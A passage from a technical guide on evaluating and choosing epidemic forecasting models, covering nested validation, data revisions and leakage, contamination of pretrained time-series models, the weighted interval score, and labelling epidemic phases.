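Testing the winning model on a single block of later dates corrects for the luck in its validation score, but it evaluates only one choice of model. An agency that chooses a model every year may want to know how well its selection method works.

A nested layout answers that by repeating the choice inside the test. For each outer origin s, the forecaster takes the inner origins V(s), meaning all earlier origins whose outcomes were known by s, and chooses a candidate from them alone. The chosen candidate then makes the forecast from s. If S(c, t) is the score of candidate c from origin t,

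ĉ(s) = the candidate with the lowest mean S(c, t) over t in V(s)

estimated score of the procedure = the mean of S(ĉ(s), s) over all outer origins s

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the general rules for nested validation. The winner may differ from one outer test to the next, because the outer tests evaluate the selection procedure rather than a particular model. The forecaster decides in advance how to break ties, for example in favour of the simpler model. Only the outer forecasts count towards the final result. With rolling origins, nesting can require almost no extra computation, because the stored forecasts from the first loop already cover every candidate and origin, and the inner loop just averages them differently.

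*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) used nesting to compare two ways of splitting collections of series, with ten neural networks on 11 datasets. One way split the data only by time, and the other also tested each network on series missing from its training data. When 30% of the series appeared only in the final test, holding out series led to the choice of networks that forecast better, while splitting only by time gave slightly better estimates of the error. An agency that forecasts for the same states every season has little reason to hold out states, but one that plans to extend its model to new regions might have a reason to do so.

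Nesting is not always worthwhile. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested 12 algorithms on 115 classification datasets. Ordinary cross-validation generally picked an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune, but its accuracy estimate was biased. The same distinction should hold for epidemic forecasting, although the study did not test it. An agency can omit the outer origins if it only needs to choose a model, but it needs them if it has to tell hospitals how accurate its forecasts will be.

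### Choosing once a season or every few weeks

The nested layout also requires the agency to specify how it chooses a model. If it chooses once before each season, the inner origins are all the forecast dates in past seasons, and the outer origins are those in the new season. With five seasons, it can choose a model using the first two and test it on the third, then repeat this using the first three to choose and the fourth to test, and finally the first four to choose and the fifth to test. That gives about 90 outer forecasts at each horizon, but only three model choices to evaluate.

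If the agency reselects every few weeks from recent scores, it can respond to changes within a season, but those scores lag by several weeks. On February 7, the newest origin with all four outcomes is January 3, so a window of the last six fully scored origins runs from November 29 to January 3. If admissions peak in the first week of February, every outcome in that window belongs to the growth phase. In the three-model example, the agency would switch to model B, which extends the trend, just before B overshoots.

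One-week-ahead scores are available sooner, for origins up to January 24. But choosing a model for four-week forecasts by its one-week scores assumes that the same model is best at both horizons. This may not hold, because a trend model's errors grow quickly with the horizon.

Choosing a model once and reselecting are different procedures with different expected scores, so the agency can infer little about one from a good result for the other. The agency can compare them on the same outer origins, but if it compares dozens of variants this way, it is using those origins for validation and needs new ones for the test.

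### Data as they stood at the time

The pseudocode cuts the data "as it stood on t", before later corrections. This version of the dataset is called a data vintage. Deleting the rows after t isn't enough to recover it, because health agencies revise their counts for weeks after first publishing them. According to *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, case counts typically rise as late reports come in, while percentages, such as the share of insurance claims that involve COVID-19, can move in either direction. In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) tracked 21 kinds of US COVID-19 data through the second half of 2020. For the median kind, the first published value was off by 32% on average. Death counts were off by only about 5%, but took around three weeks to settle.

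Incomplete counts can make a growing epidemic seem to shrink. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* describes a forecast from July 8, 2020, which followed an apparent fall in cases over the last days of June. Late reporting caused the apparent fall, even though the forecasters had corrected for the usual delays. The forecast predicted a decline with unusually high confidence and was too low for every day that followed.

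A replay with final data hides this problem and improves some models' scores more than others'. In the earlier example, admissions rose from 800 to 1,000 and kept growing by 25% a week, reaching about 2,440 in week four. Suppose the 1,000 had first been reported as 900. With final data, model B forecasts week four exactly, and model A, which repeats the last count, is 1,440 too low. In real time, B would have estimated growth of 12.5% and forecast about 1,440, which is 1,000 too low, while A would have been 1,540 too low. Using the early count therefore adds 1,000 to B's error but only 100 to A's, reducing B's lead from 1,440 to 540.

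McDonald and colleagues measured the effect by running the same models on both vintage and final data. Using final data improved the average WIS by up to 10% and changed the models' ranking. Three of the five extra data sources came from medical insurance claims. Two models that each used one of these sources performed about equally on final data, but on vintage data one was clearly better because its source had milder revisions. The other easily beat a model with no extra source on final data but did no better than it on vintage data, so an agency that validated on final data could have adopted a source that did not improve its forecasts.

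A prominent recent case involved Google. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2026 that an AI system had written COVID-19 forecasting software that beat CDC's ensemble by 11% on mean WIS in the 2024–25 season. The ensemble's forecasts dated from the time, but Google's were retrospective and used final data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count later changed:

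| Later change in the last count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The lead disappears where the data barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week account for a fifth of the difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually all of the 11%. That conclusion is a little strong, since the ratio is already 0.92 where the last count changed by only 1–5%, and weeks with large revisions may differ from other weeks in other ways. Rerunning Google's software on vintage data would separate these explanations. In any case, the 11% is not good evidence of better forecasting. Better evidence came the next season, when a revised version of the system submitted forecasts in real time and topped the hub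 rankings for all three diseases it covered. Bracher and Funk recommend such prospective evaluation, in which teams submit forecasts before the outcomes are known, over any replay.

A replay needs an archive of vintages. *COVIDcast*, the database that McDonald and colleagues used, has an "as of" feature for retrieving past versions. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* explains that the CMU-TimeSeries team used this feature to build its forecasts. An agency without an archive can start saving a weekly copy of its data. Until it has enough copies, it can imitate old vintages by removing the share of recent cases that usually arrives late. For norovirus in England in 2023–24, *An application of nowcasting methods* puts that share at about 20% of each week's cases. Removing late cases reproduces the usual delays but not the occasional large correction.

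Vintages also affect how a forecaster trains a model. Even in the right vintage, the older counts are mostly final while the newest are still subject to revision, so the model trains on mostly complete data and then forecasts from incomplete data. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a remedy from economics, which is to train on early releases that have been revised as little as the latest figures.

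The forecaster should score forecasts against settled counts. Kamarthi and colleagues found that scoring against first releases made leading COVID-19 models look more accurate than they were. The exception is the inner loop of a nested layout, which can use only the outcomes as they stood at the outer origin.

### Other ways for the future to get in

Smoothing the whole series with a centred seven-day average before cutting it leaks future counts into the training data, because the average uses the three days after each date. A trailing average avoids this. Repairing the data can also cause leaks. Reich and colleagues replaced runs of zeros, together with the catch-up count on the following day, by their average. If a forecaster does this before cutting and an origin falls on a holiday Monday with no reports, Monday's value will include part of Tuesday's count. Scaling is riskier still, because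 dividing a season's counts by their maximum reveals how high the peak will be. Doing all of these steps inside the loop, after the cut, prevents the leaks.

Data that arrive late lose some or all of their value. As *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* points out, an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of cases but takes a week to arrive gives only one week's warning. McDonald and colleagues made an exception for Google searches about loss of smell and taste. Google began publishing these figures only in September 2020, at least a week late, but the test used them from June with no delay because the researchers considered the delay avoidable. The search data were the only source that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising. Since forecasters in 2020 did not have the data that promptly, this result shows only how much the searches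 could have helped if Google had published them without delay.

### Pretrained models that have seen the test period

Cutting the data at each origin does not prevent leakage in pretrained models such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM, because their training data may extend past the origin. These time-series foundation models can forecast a new series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data used to train 22 such models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are also hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names and in rescaled versions.

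GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard for such models run by Salesforce, tightened its rules for this reason. On August 5, 2025, after independent groups asked for fairer comparisons, it added a column showing whether a model's training data included any of the test data. On August 25, it introduced a "zero-shot" label for models trained on neither the test data nor the earlier part of the same series, which the benchmark offers for training. Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* guide still allows models to train on that earlier part, but they now count as "pretrained". Chronos-2 ranked first among pretrained models on April 9, 2026, and according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) it had trained on some of the earlier data, but not on the test data.

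The labels depend on developers disclosing their training data. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) excluded two entries, including the first version of TimesFM, because their developers had declared a leak. Another benchmark, *fev-bench* (2025), replaces a model's results on any dataset the model was trained on with those of an older model. It also relies on disclosure, because detecting such leaks automatically is an unsolved problem.

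A model correctly labelled "zero-shot" has not trained on the benchmark's own series, but it may have trained on other series from the same weeks, which is a serious problem for epidemics. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in Madrid in which a model forecast metro ridership without training on it. Its error was 43% lower when its training data on buses, trains and roads covered the test period than when those data ended as the test period began. In their own experiment, they trained small models on 484 series and had them forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Including the 2020 values of seven other stock indices in the training data cut the average error during the crash by about 12%, although the benefit appeared in only eight of ten runs.

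Flu epidemics in neighbouring states are linked at least as closely as stock markets are. Training a model on one state's 2024–25 admissions effectively tells it when the neighbouring state's wave peaked, which gives it an unfair advantage at the peak, where the other candidates do worst. Meyer and colleagues therefore want every test date to fall after the training data end for every model in the comparison. An agency that follows this rule may have few origins left. If a candidate's training data run to the summer of 2026, in December 2026 the agency can test it only on the first weeks of the current season.

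## Scoring the forecasts and averaging the scores

Once the outcomes are known, the agency has to reduce each candidate's 11,400 forecasts (57 origins × 50 states × 4 horizons) to one number. It must decide how to score a single forecast and how to average the scores, and either decision can change which model it chooses.

### The weighted interval score

Forecast hubs collect each forecast as a median and a set of prediction intervals. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score such forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS).

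The calculation starts with a score for each interval. If an interval runs from l to u and should miss the outcome y with probability α, its score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y is outside it)

The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median m:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ) ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions and an 80% interval from 70 to 140, and the outcome is 160. Here α is 0.2, so each admission between the interval and the outcome adds 10 points to the interval's score. The interval is 70 wide and its upper end is 20 too low, so its score is 70 + 200 = 270. The median is 60 too low, so the WIS is (0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 270) / 1.5 = 38. About 5 of those points come from the interval's width and 33 from forecasting too low.

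A wider interval, from 50 to 170, would have contained the outcome and reduced the WIS to 28. But if the outcome had been 110, the wider interval would have scored 11 and the narrower one 8, so forecasters can't improve their average simply by making every interval wide.

The penalty of 2/α makes the WIS a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting their true probabilities. Raising the top of an 80% interval by one admission always adds 1 to the interval score for the extra width, but reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome is still above the interval. The change improves the score on average as long as the chance of an outcome above the interval is more than 10%. The best upper limit leaves exactly a 10% chance of a higher outcome, as an honest 80% interval does.

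US hubs ask for 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, plus the median. The WIS is in the same units as the counts and equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater forecasting, calls the WIS the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts.

Earlier flu challenges used the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It cannot be calculated from a few intervals, and it becomes infinitely bad if that probability was zero. FluSight used to cap the penalty, which made the score improper. The logarithmic score and the WIS can also rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a wide spread with one that has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave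 190 a higher probability. The second gets a better WIS, 88 against 104 (lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. For planning hospital beds, closeness seems the better criterion. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences.

### Large places and peak weeks

The WIS measures errors in numbers of admissions, so places with more admissions have more influence on an average score. Suppose one state has 2,000 admissions a week and another has 20. One model misses by 10% in the large state and 50% in the small one, so its errors are 200 and 10. A second model misses by 12% and 5%, so its errors are 240 and 1. The first model has the lower average error, 105 against 120.5, although its error in the small state is ten times as large.

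*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For the hub ensemble's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, the WIS rose roughly with the 0.88 power of the median forecast, so a tenfold increase in the median forecast makes the score about 7.5 times as large. The effect is extreme for national totals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) left out the national forecasts when averaging scores across US locations, so that they would not dominate the state scores.

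Peak weeks have extra influence for the same reason. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, the group behind CMU-TimeSeries, reports that flu scores for the group's models were about twice as bad at the peak as before or after it. The group defined the peak as all weeks when a state's admissions were at least half their maximum, which averaged about seven weeks in a season with 26 forecast dates. If scores in those weeks were twice as high as in the others, about a quarter of the dates contributed over 40% of the total score.

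Long horizons can also dominate an average score taken across horizons. In Cramer and colleagues' data, the baseline's average WIS was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead. Bracher and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at each horizon separately.

This weighting is reasonable for an agency that has to find beds, since being 200 beds short is worse than being 10 short. However, predicting a wave early does little to improve a model's score, because admissions are still low and even a large percentage error amounts to only a few people. The ranking also mostly reflects Texas and California, so it is a poor guide for a small state choosing a model.

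### Scores on the log scale

A forecaster can reduce the influence of large counts by taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. The raw error is 100 if a model forecasts 100 and the outcome is 200, but only 10 if it forecasts 10 and the outcome is 20. On the log scale, both errors are ln 2, or about 0.69, because both forecasts were half the outcome.

Bosse and colleagues show that the error after taking logs also measures how well a model forecasts the growth rate. If the count at the origin is y₀ and grows at an average rate r for t weeks, it reaches y₀ × exp(rt). The absolute error after taking logs is then t times the absolute error in the growth rate, whatever the value of y₀. The raw error is larger when a forecast overestimates the growth rate than when it underestimates it by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 200 has twice the raw error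 of a forecast of 50, although their growth rates are equally far off.

The choice of scale affects which errors matter most. If a model forecasts 20 admissions at the start of a wave and 60 patients arrive, its raw error is 40 and its log error is 1.10. If it later forecasts 1,500 at the peak and 1,000 arrive, its raw error is 500 but its log error is only 0.41. An agency that wants early warning may prefer the log scale, while one that wants to avoid opening an unneeded ward may prefer raw counts.

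Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales on seven models that forecast cases and deaths for 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. For a single forecast, the models' ranking was usually similar on both scales. The rankings differed much more after averaging over dates and countries, because the scales weight them differently. For cases, ILM-EKF, a model that tended to overshoot, did better on the log scale, and the hub's baseline did worse. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

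A drawback of the log scale is that its scores measure relative error, while hospitals plan staffing by the number of beds. It also gives errors in very small counts a large effect on the score. Zero has no logarithm, so forecasters usually add 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. A forecast of 0 when 3 people arrive then has the same error, ln 4, as a forecast of 249 when 999 arrive. Adding 10 instead reduces the error for the small count to 0.26 and barely changes the other, at 1.36. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the added constant matters little for counts more than five times its size, and they recommend plotting how different constants change the weight of each place.

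The log scale also gives quiet weeks more influence. An origin in a long, flat stretch adds little to the total on the raw scale, but on the log scale it can count as much as an origin at the peak. The number of origins the agency includes from each phase then matters more.

The order of the steps matters because taking logarithms after computing the WIS gives an improper score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues with a true spread of 1, forecasters could get a better expected score by reporting a spread of 0.9. A geometric mean of individual WIS values has the same flaw, since it is the exponential of their average logarithm. Delphi reports both the geometric and the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is useful for describing typical performance, but an agency that used it to choose models would tend to favour overconfident ones.

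### The average as a weighted sum

Whichever scale the agency uses, it can write a candidate's average as a weighted sum over origins t, places p and horizons h:

average score of c = Σ w(t, p, h) × S(c, t, p, h)

The weights w are the same for every candidate, cannot be negative and add up to one. In a plain mean, each weight is 1/11,400. The average of a proper score remains proper if the agency fixes the weights in advance. Weights that depend on the outcomes can distort the average, as can happen when an agency marks the phases of the epidemic after seeing the finished curve.

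When forecasts have equal weights, those with larger scores contribute more to the average. Dividing each state's scores by its population is one way to make the states' influence more equal, and it can change which model is chosen. Among Delphi's own flu models in 2024–25, the submitted version of CMU-TimeSeries had the best mean WIS, but when the group measured errors per 100,000 people, windowed_seasonal_nssp was about 10% better.

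The weight given to each horizon can matter just as much. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* found that ARIMA and a smooth-curve model did best one and two weeks ahead in most regions. Three and four weeks ahead, the best forecasts came from unweighted ensembles of models that build a wave from overlapping smaller waves. An agency that needs a week's notice to call in staff and one that needs a month's notice to postpone operations could reasonably choose different models from the same scores. An agency that needs both could use a different model for each horizon.

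### Other rules applied to the three models

The equal average over growth, peak and decline chose model C, which damps the trend. Applying other rules to the same nine scores gives these results (lower is better throughout):

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the phases | 30 | 32 | 27 | C |
| Mean rank | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | B |
| Geometric mean of ratios to A | 1 | 0.928 | 0.905 | C |
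| Arithmetic mean of ratios to A | 1 | 1.10 | 0.93 | C |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.03 | B |
| Worst ratio to the best model in a phase | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | C |
| Plain mean with 1 growth, 1 peak and 10 decline origins | 22.5 | 20 | 21 | B |

B has the best mean rank because it comes first in two phases and can do no worse than third at the peak, however far it overshoots. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the agency adds two weak models that score about 45, 50 and 25 in the three phases. Nobody would choose them, because they are worse than C in every phase, but they push B from third to fifth at the peak. B's mean rank then worsens to 2.33 while C's stays at 2.00, which puts C ahead of B.

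Ranks are still useful for describing models. Cramer and colleagues ranked 28 models on every COVID-19 death forecast and rescaled the ranks so that 1 was best and 0 worst. Like C, the hub's ensemble was rarely first but seldom far behind. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one in the top half more than 75% of the time, and it had the best average score.

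Ratios to a baseline put easy and hard phases on a common scale, but ranking models by the arithmetic mean of these ratios can give an order that changes with the baseline. C ranks first when A is the baseline, but B ranks first when B is the baseline, because the large ratios of A and C in growth outweigh their small ratios at the peak. The geometric mean gives the same order with any baseline, but it treats halving the error in one phase as cancelling a doubling in another. B halves A's error in growth and doubles it at the peak, which makes its error 20 points lower in growth but 30 points higher at the peak.

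*EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts for European power markets, avoids these problems within each series by adding up each model's scores before dividing by the baseline's total over the same days. This always ranks the models in the same order as the plain mean. With A as the baseline, the ratio is 1.07 for B and 0.90 for C.

The worst-phase rule suits an agency that wants to avoid very poor forecasts in any part of the season. Its weakness is that each model's result depends on a single phase, often the one with the fewest origins, and on how well the best competitor forecast that phase.

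The plain mean in the last row uses the same scores as the equal average, and only the number of origins in each phase differs. B gains 3 points on C at every decline origin but trails by a total of 18 points over one growth and one peak origin, so six decline origins produce a tie and more than six put B ahead. An agency that runs its origins far into the spring can change its choice of model without noticing.

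### Failures and steadiness

A mean penalises large failures in proportion to their size. In Cramer and colleagues' comparison of COVID-19 models, the 50% intervals of a model called epiforecasts-ensemble1 contained 46% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 87%, better on both counts than most of the other models. Its error was still more than three times the baseline's and the worst of all 28 models, probably because a small share of its forecasts missed by enormous amounts. Averaging the model's ranks instead of its scores would have hidden most of the effect of those misses.

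Delphi saw a milder version of this in its linear trend model, a relative of model B. Most of the model's scores at the peak and during the decline were good, but a few were extremely bad.

However, a model can have the best mean score even if it does badly in one phase. If B scored 2 in the growth phase instead of 20, its average would fall from 32 to 26 and it would beat C, even though its peak score would still be twice A's. The gain in the growth phase might be worth the bad peak, and choosing B would then be right. An agency that cannot accept a bad peak needs a separate condition. For example, it could reject any model that scores more than 1.5 times as high as the last-value baseline (A) in any phase, then choose the model with the best average from the rest. That condition would exclude B and keep C, which never scores more than 1.2 times as high as A.

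### Missing forecasts and relative WIS

In its own replay, an agency can run every candidate from every origin. If a model crashes or fails to fit, the agency can score the forecast it would have published instead, perhaps the baseline's, so that the candidate's score reflects these failures.

Hubs cannot do this, because teams join late, skip weeks and cover different states. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* notes that a model scored mostly in low-incidence periods gets a better plain average. Suppose model D is 10% worse than C in every phase but submits nothing at the peak. Its average over growth and decline is 24.75, which looks better than C's average of 27 with the peak included.

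The hubs' usual remedy is to compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. If R(i, m) is model i's mean WIS divided by model m's on those shared forecasts, then with M models

θ(i) = [ R(i, 1) × R(i, 2) × … × R(i, M) ]^(1/M)

relative WIS of i = θ(i) / θ(baseline)

A relative WIS below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. When every model has made every forecast, the formula reduces to the model's mean WIS divided by the baseline's. Cramer and colleagues used relative WIS to compare models for COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks. The ensemble scored 0.61, or about 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for which forecasts each model made. Of the 28 models, 18 scored below 1.

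Pairwise comparison handles model D correctly. On the forecasts that C and D share, D's mean is 24.75 and C's is 22.5, so the ratio is 1.1. But the method works only if a model's performance relative to the others would have been similar on the forecasts it missed. Suppose B, which extends the trend, submits nothing at the peak, and A is the baseline:

| Model | Relative WIS, all forecasts | Relative WIS, B missing at the peak |
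|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 |

B moves from last to first by skipping the phase in which it does worst. The pairwise method can correct for missing weeks that are hard for every model, but it cannot correct for how much worse B would have forecast those weeks than the other models did.

Hubs limit the problem by excluding models with too many gaps. Cramer and colleagues required eligible forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks, and their results changed little with other thresholds. A model could still meet that requirement and miss every week around a peak, so an agency using published hub scores should check which weeks are missing, as well as how many.

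### Hub practice in 2025 and 2026

Hubs still use the WIS but do not all average it the same way. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* took logarithms of the counts, left out national forecasts and excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the possible forecasts. The FluSight ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models. CDC says it used a geometric mean to calculate relative WIS, but doesn't make clear whether it took the geometric mean of individual scores, which would be improper, or only of the ratios between models' mean scores.

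CDC's longer comparisons now also use the log scale. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) used relative WIS on that scale for all the hospital admission seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25.

Hub software lets each hub choose the scale for scoring. The scoring function described in hubverse's *score model out* uses raw counts by default and calculates a mean score for each model. A hub can also request the log scale, relative scores or both scales together. Hubverse's *Package 'hubPredEvalsData'*, the documentation for a related tool, describes score files with the log-scale WIS in a column beside the ordinary WIS.

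Reporting both scales shows whether a model's lead depends on large counts. An agency that has to choose one model should still decide which scale to base the choice on before it sees the rankings. Otherwise, it can pick the scale that favours the model it already likes.

### Giving recent origins more weight

An agency may have good reasons to trust recent scores more. A new variant may have changed how quickly waves grow, or hospitals may have changed how they report admissions. On a hub, the models also change during a season. That last reason does not apply in a replay, where the agency runs the current version of each candidate from every origin.

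The simplest way to emphasize recent forecasts is to exclude those older than a cut-off. Code in Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) sorts states by how well CMU-TimeSeries performed in each over only the last eight weeks of forecasts. This helps identify where a model is currently forecasting poorly, but eight consecutive weeks can easily fall within one phase of an epidemic. A smoother method multiplies an origin's weight by a factor λ for each week of age. With λ = 0.9, the weight halves about every six and a half weeks.

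Unequal weights make the average noisier. If the scores were independent and equally variable, a weighted average would be as precise as a plain average of this many scores:

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For a long series with weekly weights, the effective number of origins is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is 19 when λ is 0.9 and 9 when λ is 0.8. The true numbers are lower because forecasts from neighbouring origins share outcomes.

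Weekly discounting also changes how much weight each phase gets. Suppose that by late spring the decline has 90% of the weight and growth and the peak have 5% each. The average scores are 21.5 for model A, 18.4 for B and 20.2 for C. The agency would therefore choose B just as the season ends and use it going into the next one.

Discounting whole seasons avoids this. The agency can give every origin in the latest season a weight of 1 and halve the weight for each earlier season. Each season's growth, peak and decline then keep their original proportions. This again reduces precision, since five seasons weighted this way are worth only about 2.8 equally weighted ones. With so few seasons, an agency needs a specific reason to discount the older ones, such as a change in who gets tested. Even then, it might do better to drop the seasons before the change and weight the rest equally.

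## Covering growth, peak and decline without using hindsight

To average scores over growth, peak and decline, an agency needs a rule for assigning each week to a phase. A rule that uses the completed epidemic curve can change which model scores best and can favour a model that predicts surges far too often.

### Ways to label a phase

The simplest rule sets a threshold for the growth rate. An agency might label a week "rising" if admissions are more than 10% above the previous week's, "falling" if they are more than 10% below, and "level" otherwise. When counts are noisy, an estimate of the growth rate with its uncertainty works better. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) estimates the growth rate of flu hospitalisations on July 19 at −0.03 a day, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.01 and a 7% probability that cases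 were still increasing. An agency that requires 90% certainty would label that date "falling", but one that requires 95% would not.

Another rule labels each week by comparing admissions with the season's maximum. Delphi's review of the 2024–25 season defines the peak as the weeks when a state had at least half of its maximum admissions. Earlier weeks count as growth and later weeks as decline. This rule is easy to compute but crude. Oregon had two equally high peaks, so the whole period between them was counted as part of a single peak. For COVID-19, Delphi had to add a "flat" label for places without a clear season. In 11 places, including California and Florida, the weeks labeled as the peak made up more than 60% of the season.

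Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, classified weeks by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. They labelled a week "increasing" if this number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and "decreasing" if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increase and the following decrease were peaks, and weeks between a decrease and the following increase were "nadirs", or troughs.

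The rules can disagree badly about the same wave. In this invented one, admissions start at 400 and reach a maximum of 1,080:

| Week | Admissions | Weekly change | Label from growth so far | Label from half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 520 | +30% | rising | growth |
| 3 | 680 | +31% | rising | peak |
| 4 | 850 | +25% | rising | peak |
| 5 | 1,000 | +18% | rising | peak |
| 6 | 1,080 | +8% | level | peak |
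| 7 | 1,010 | −6% | level | peak |
| 8 | 860 | −15% | falling | peak |
| 9 | 690 | −20% | falling | peak |
| 10 | 520 | −25% | falling | decline |

Delphi's rule counts week 3 as part of the peak, even though admissions are growing at their fastest rate that week. A model may therefore score poorly "at the peak" because it failed to keep up with growth.

### What a forecaster can know at the origin

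Only the growth label in the table was available at the time. In week 3, nobody could know that 680 was more than half the eventual maximum. Lopez and colleagues' method also needs later data, because it counts a week as a peak only once a decrease has followed. They relabelled short dips between two increasing stretches as increasing, and for each date they took the median of several estimates published over time.

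A forecaster at the origin can see that growth has stopped, but not whether the wave has peaked. According to the New Zealand assessment's July 19 estimate, flu had peaked two to three weeks earlier, in late June or early July, but school holidays might have caused a temporary dip in growth. "Level" is therefore a more accurate label than "peak" for an origin when growth has stopped. Adding the current height of the epidemic makes the label more informative. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* describes the wastewater activity categories that CDC publishes, which range from "minimal" to "very high". A level week with very high activity is more likely to be near a peak than one with minimal activity.

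Phase labels should also be based only on the data available when the forecast was made. If late reporting hid growth at the time, as it did in Australia in July 2020, the period should not be labelled as growth, even though later data showed that it was.

The choice between labelling the origin and labelling the week being forecast also matters. Lopez and colleagues labelled the forecast week. In the invented wave, forecasts made in week 4 cover weeks 5 to 8. Their method would probably label those as one week of increase, two of peak and one of decrease, so a single origin would contribute scores to three phases. An agency choosing a model has to act at the origin, so it should label the origin.

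### Counting origins and waves

The next step is to count how many origins each phase has, and how many separate waves they come from. For the agency with three flu seasons and 57 origins, the finished curves might give this:

| Phase | Last week of season one | Season two | Season three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Peak | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Decline | 1 | 15 | 13 | 29 |

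Hindsight is harmless here because the agency is only checking what its data cover. The table shows eight peak origins, but they come from only two peaks. If both winters had a break in growth over Christmas, the agency knows little about how well its models forecast a peak in February.

Forecasting for all 50 states would turn the eight peak origins into 400 without adding another national wave. In 2024–25, the middle half of the places in Delphi's data entered the peak phase within a four-week period, between December 28 and January 25. They shared the same winter and many of the same virus strains. Averaging over more states reduces the effect of local problems, such as a reporting failure in Ohio, but not the effect of anything that hits every state at once. If such shared effects account for half the variance in one model's lead over another, 50 states provide about as much information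 as two independent ones.

Lopez and colleagues found that the COVID-19 hub ensemble's scores tended to be similar in neighbouring states. Moran's I, a measure of spatial correlation, was 0.36, where values near zero indicate no spatial pattern.

Earlier seasons are the most natural source of extra peaks, but they can be poor substitutes for the current season. Redman and Mullany report that US flu admissions peaked at under 30,000 a week in early December 2022, under 25,000 at the end of December 2023 and over 50,000 in February 2025. Delphi left the 2020–21 and 2021–22 seasons out of its models' training data because they were unusually large or small. Models' relative performance may also change between seasons. Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023) found that teams that submitted flu forecasts to FluSight in both 2021–22 and 2022–23 did not always perform consistently relative to one another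 from one season to the next. Most forecasters were also inconsistent across locations within a season.

Other countries can supply waves that are closer to independent. A New Zealand flu season that peaks around the start of July is a separate event from the US season six months later, although the hospitals, reporting system and dominant strain may differ. If the agency uses such data, it can score the models on each country separately before deciding whether to pool the results.

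The agency should add whole seasons, whatever their source. If it adds only the peak weeks of an old season, it is choosing dates by their outcome, and models that predict a peak every week will look better than they are.

### How accuracy changes with the phase

In the largest study of accuracy by phase, Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 cases that 24 teams had submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. For each model, they regressed the logarithm of the WIS on the phase, adjusting for the horizon and the number of reported cases. Most models scored better at peaks and in troughs than while cases were rising or falling. The uncertainty ranges failed most clearly during growth, when 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

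The models were also late in predicting changes in trend. They predicted an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and less often for weeks when cases were increasing.

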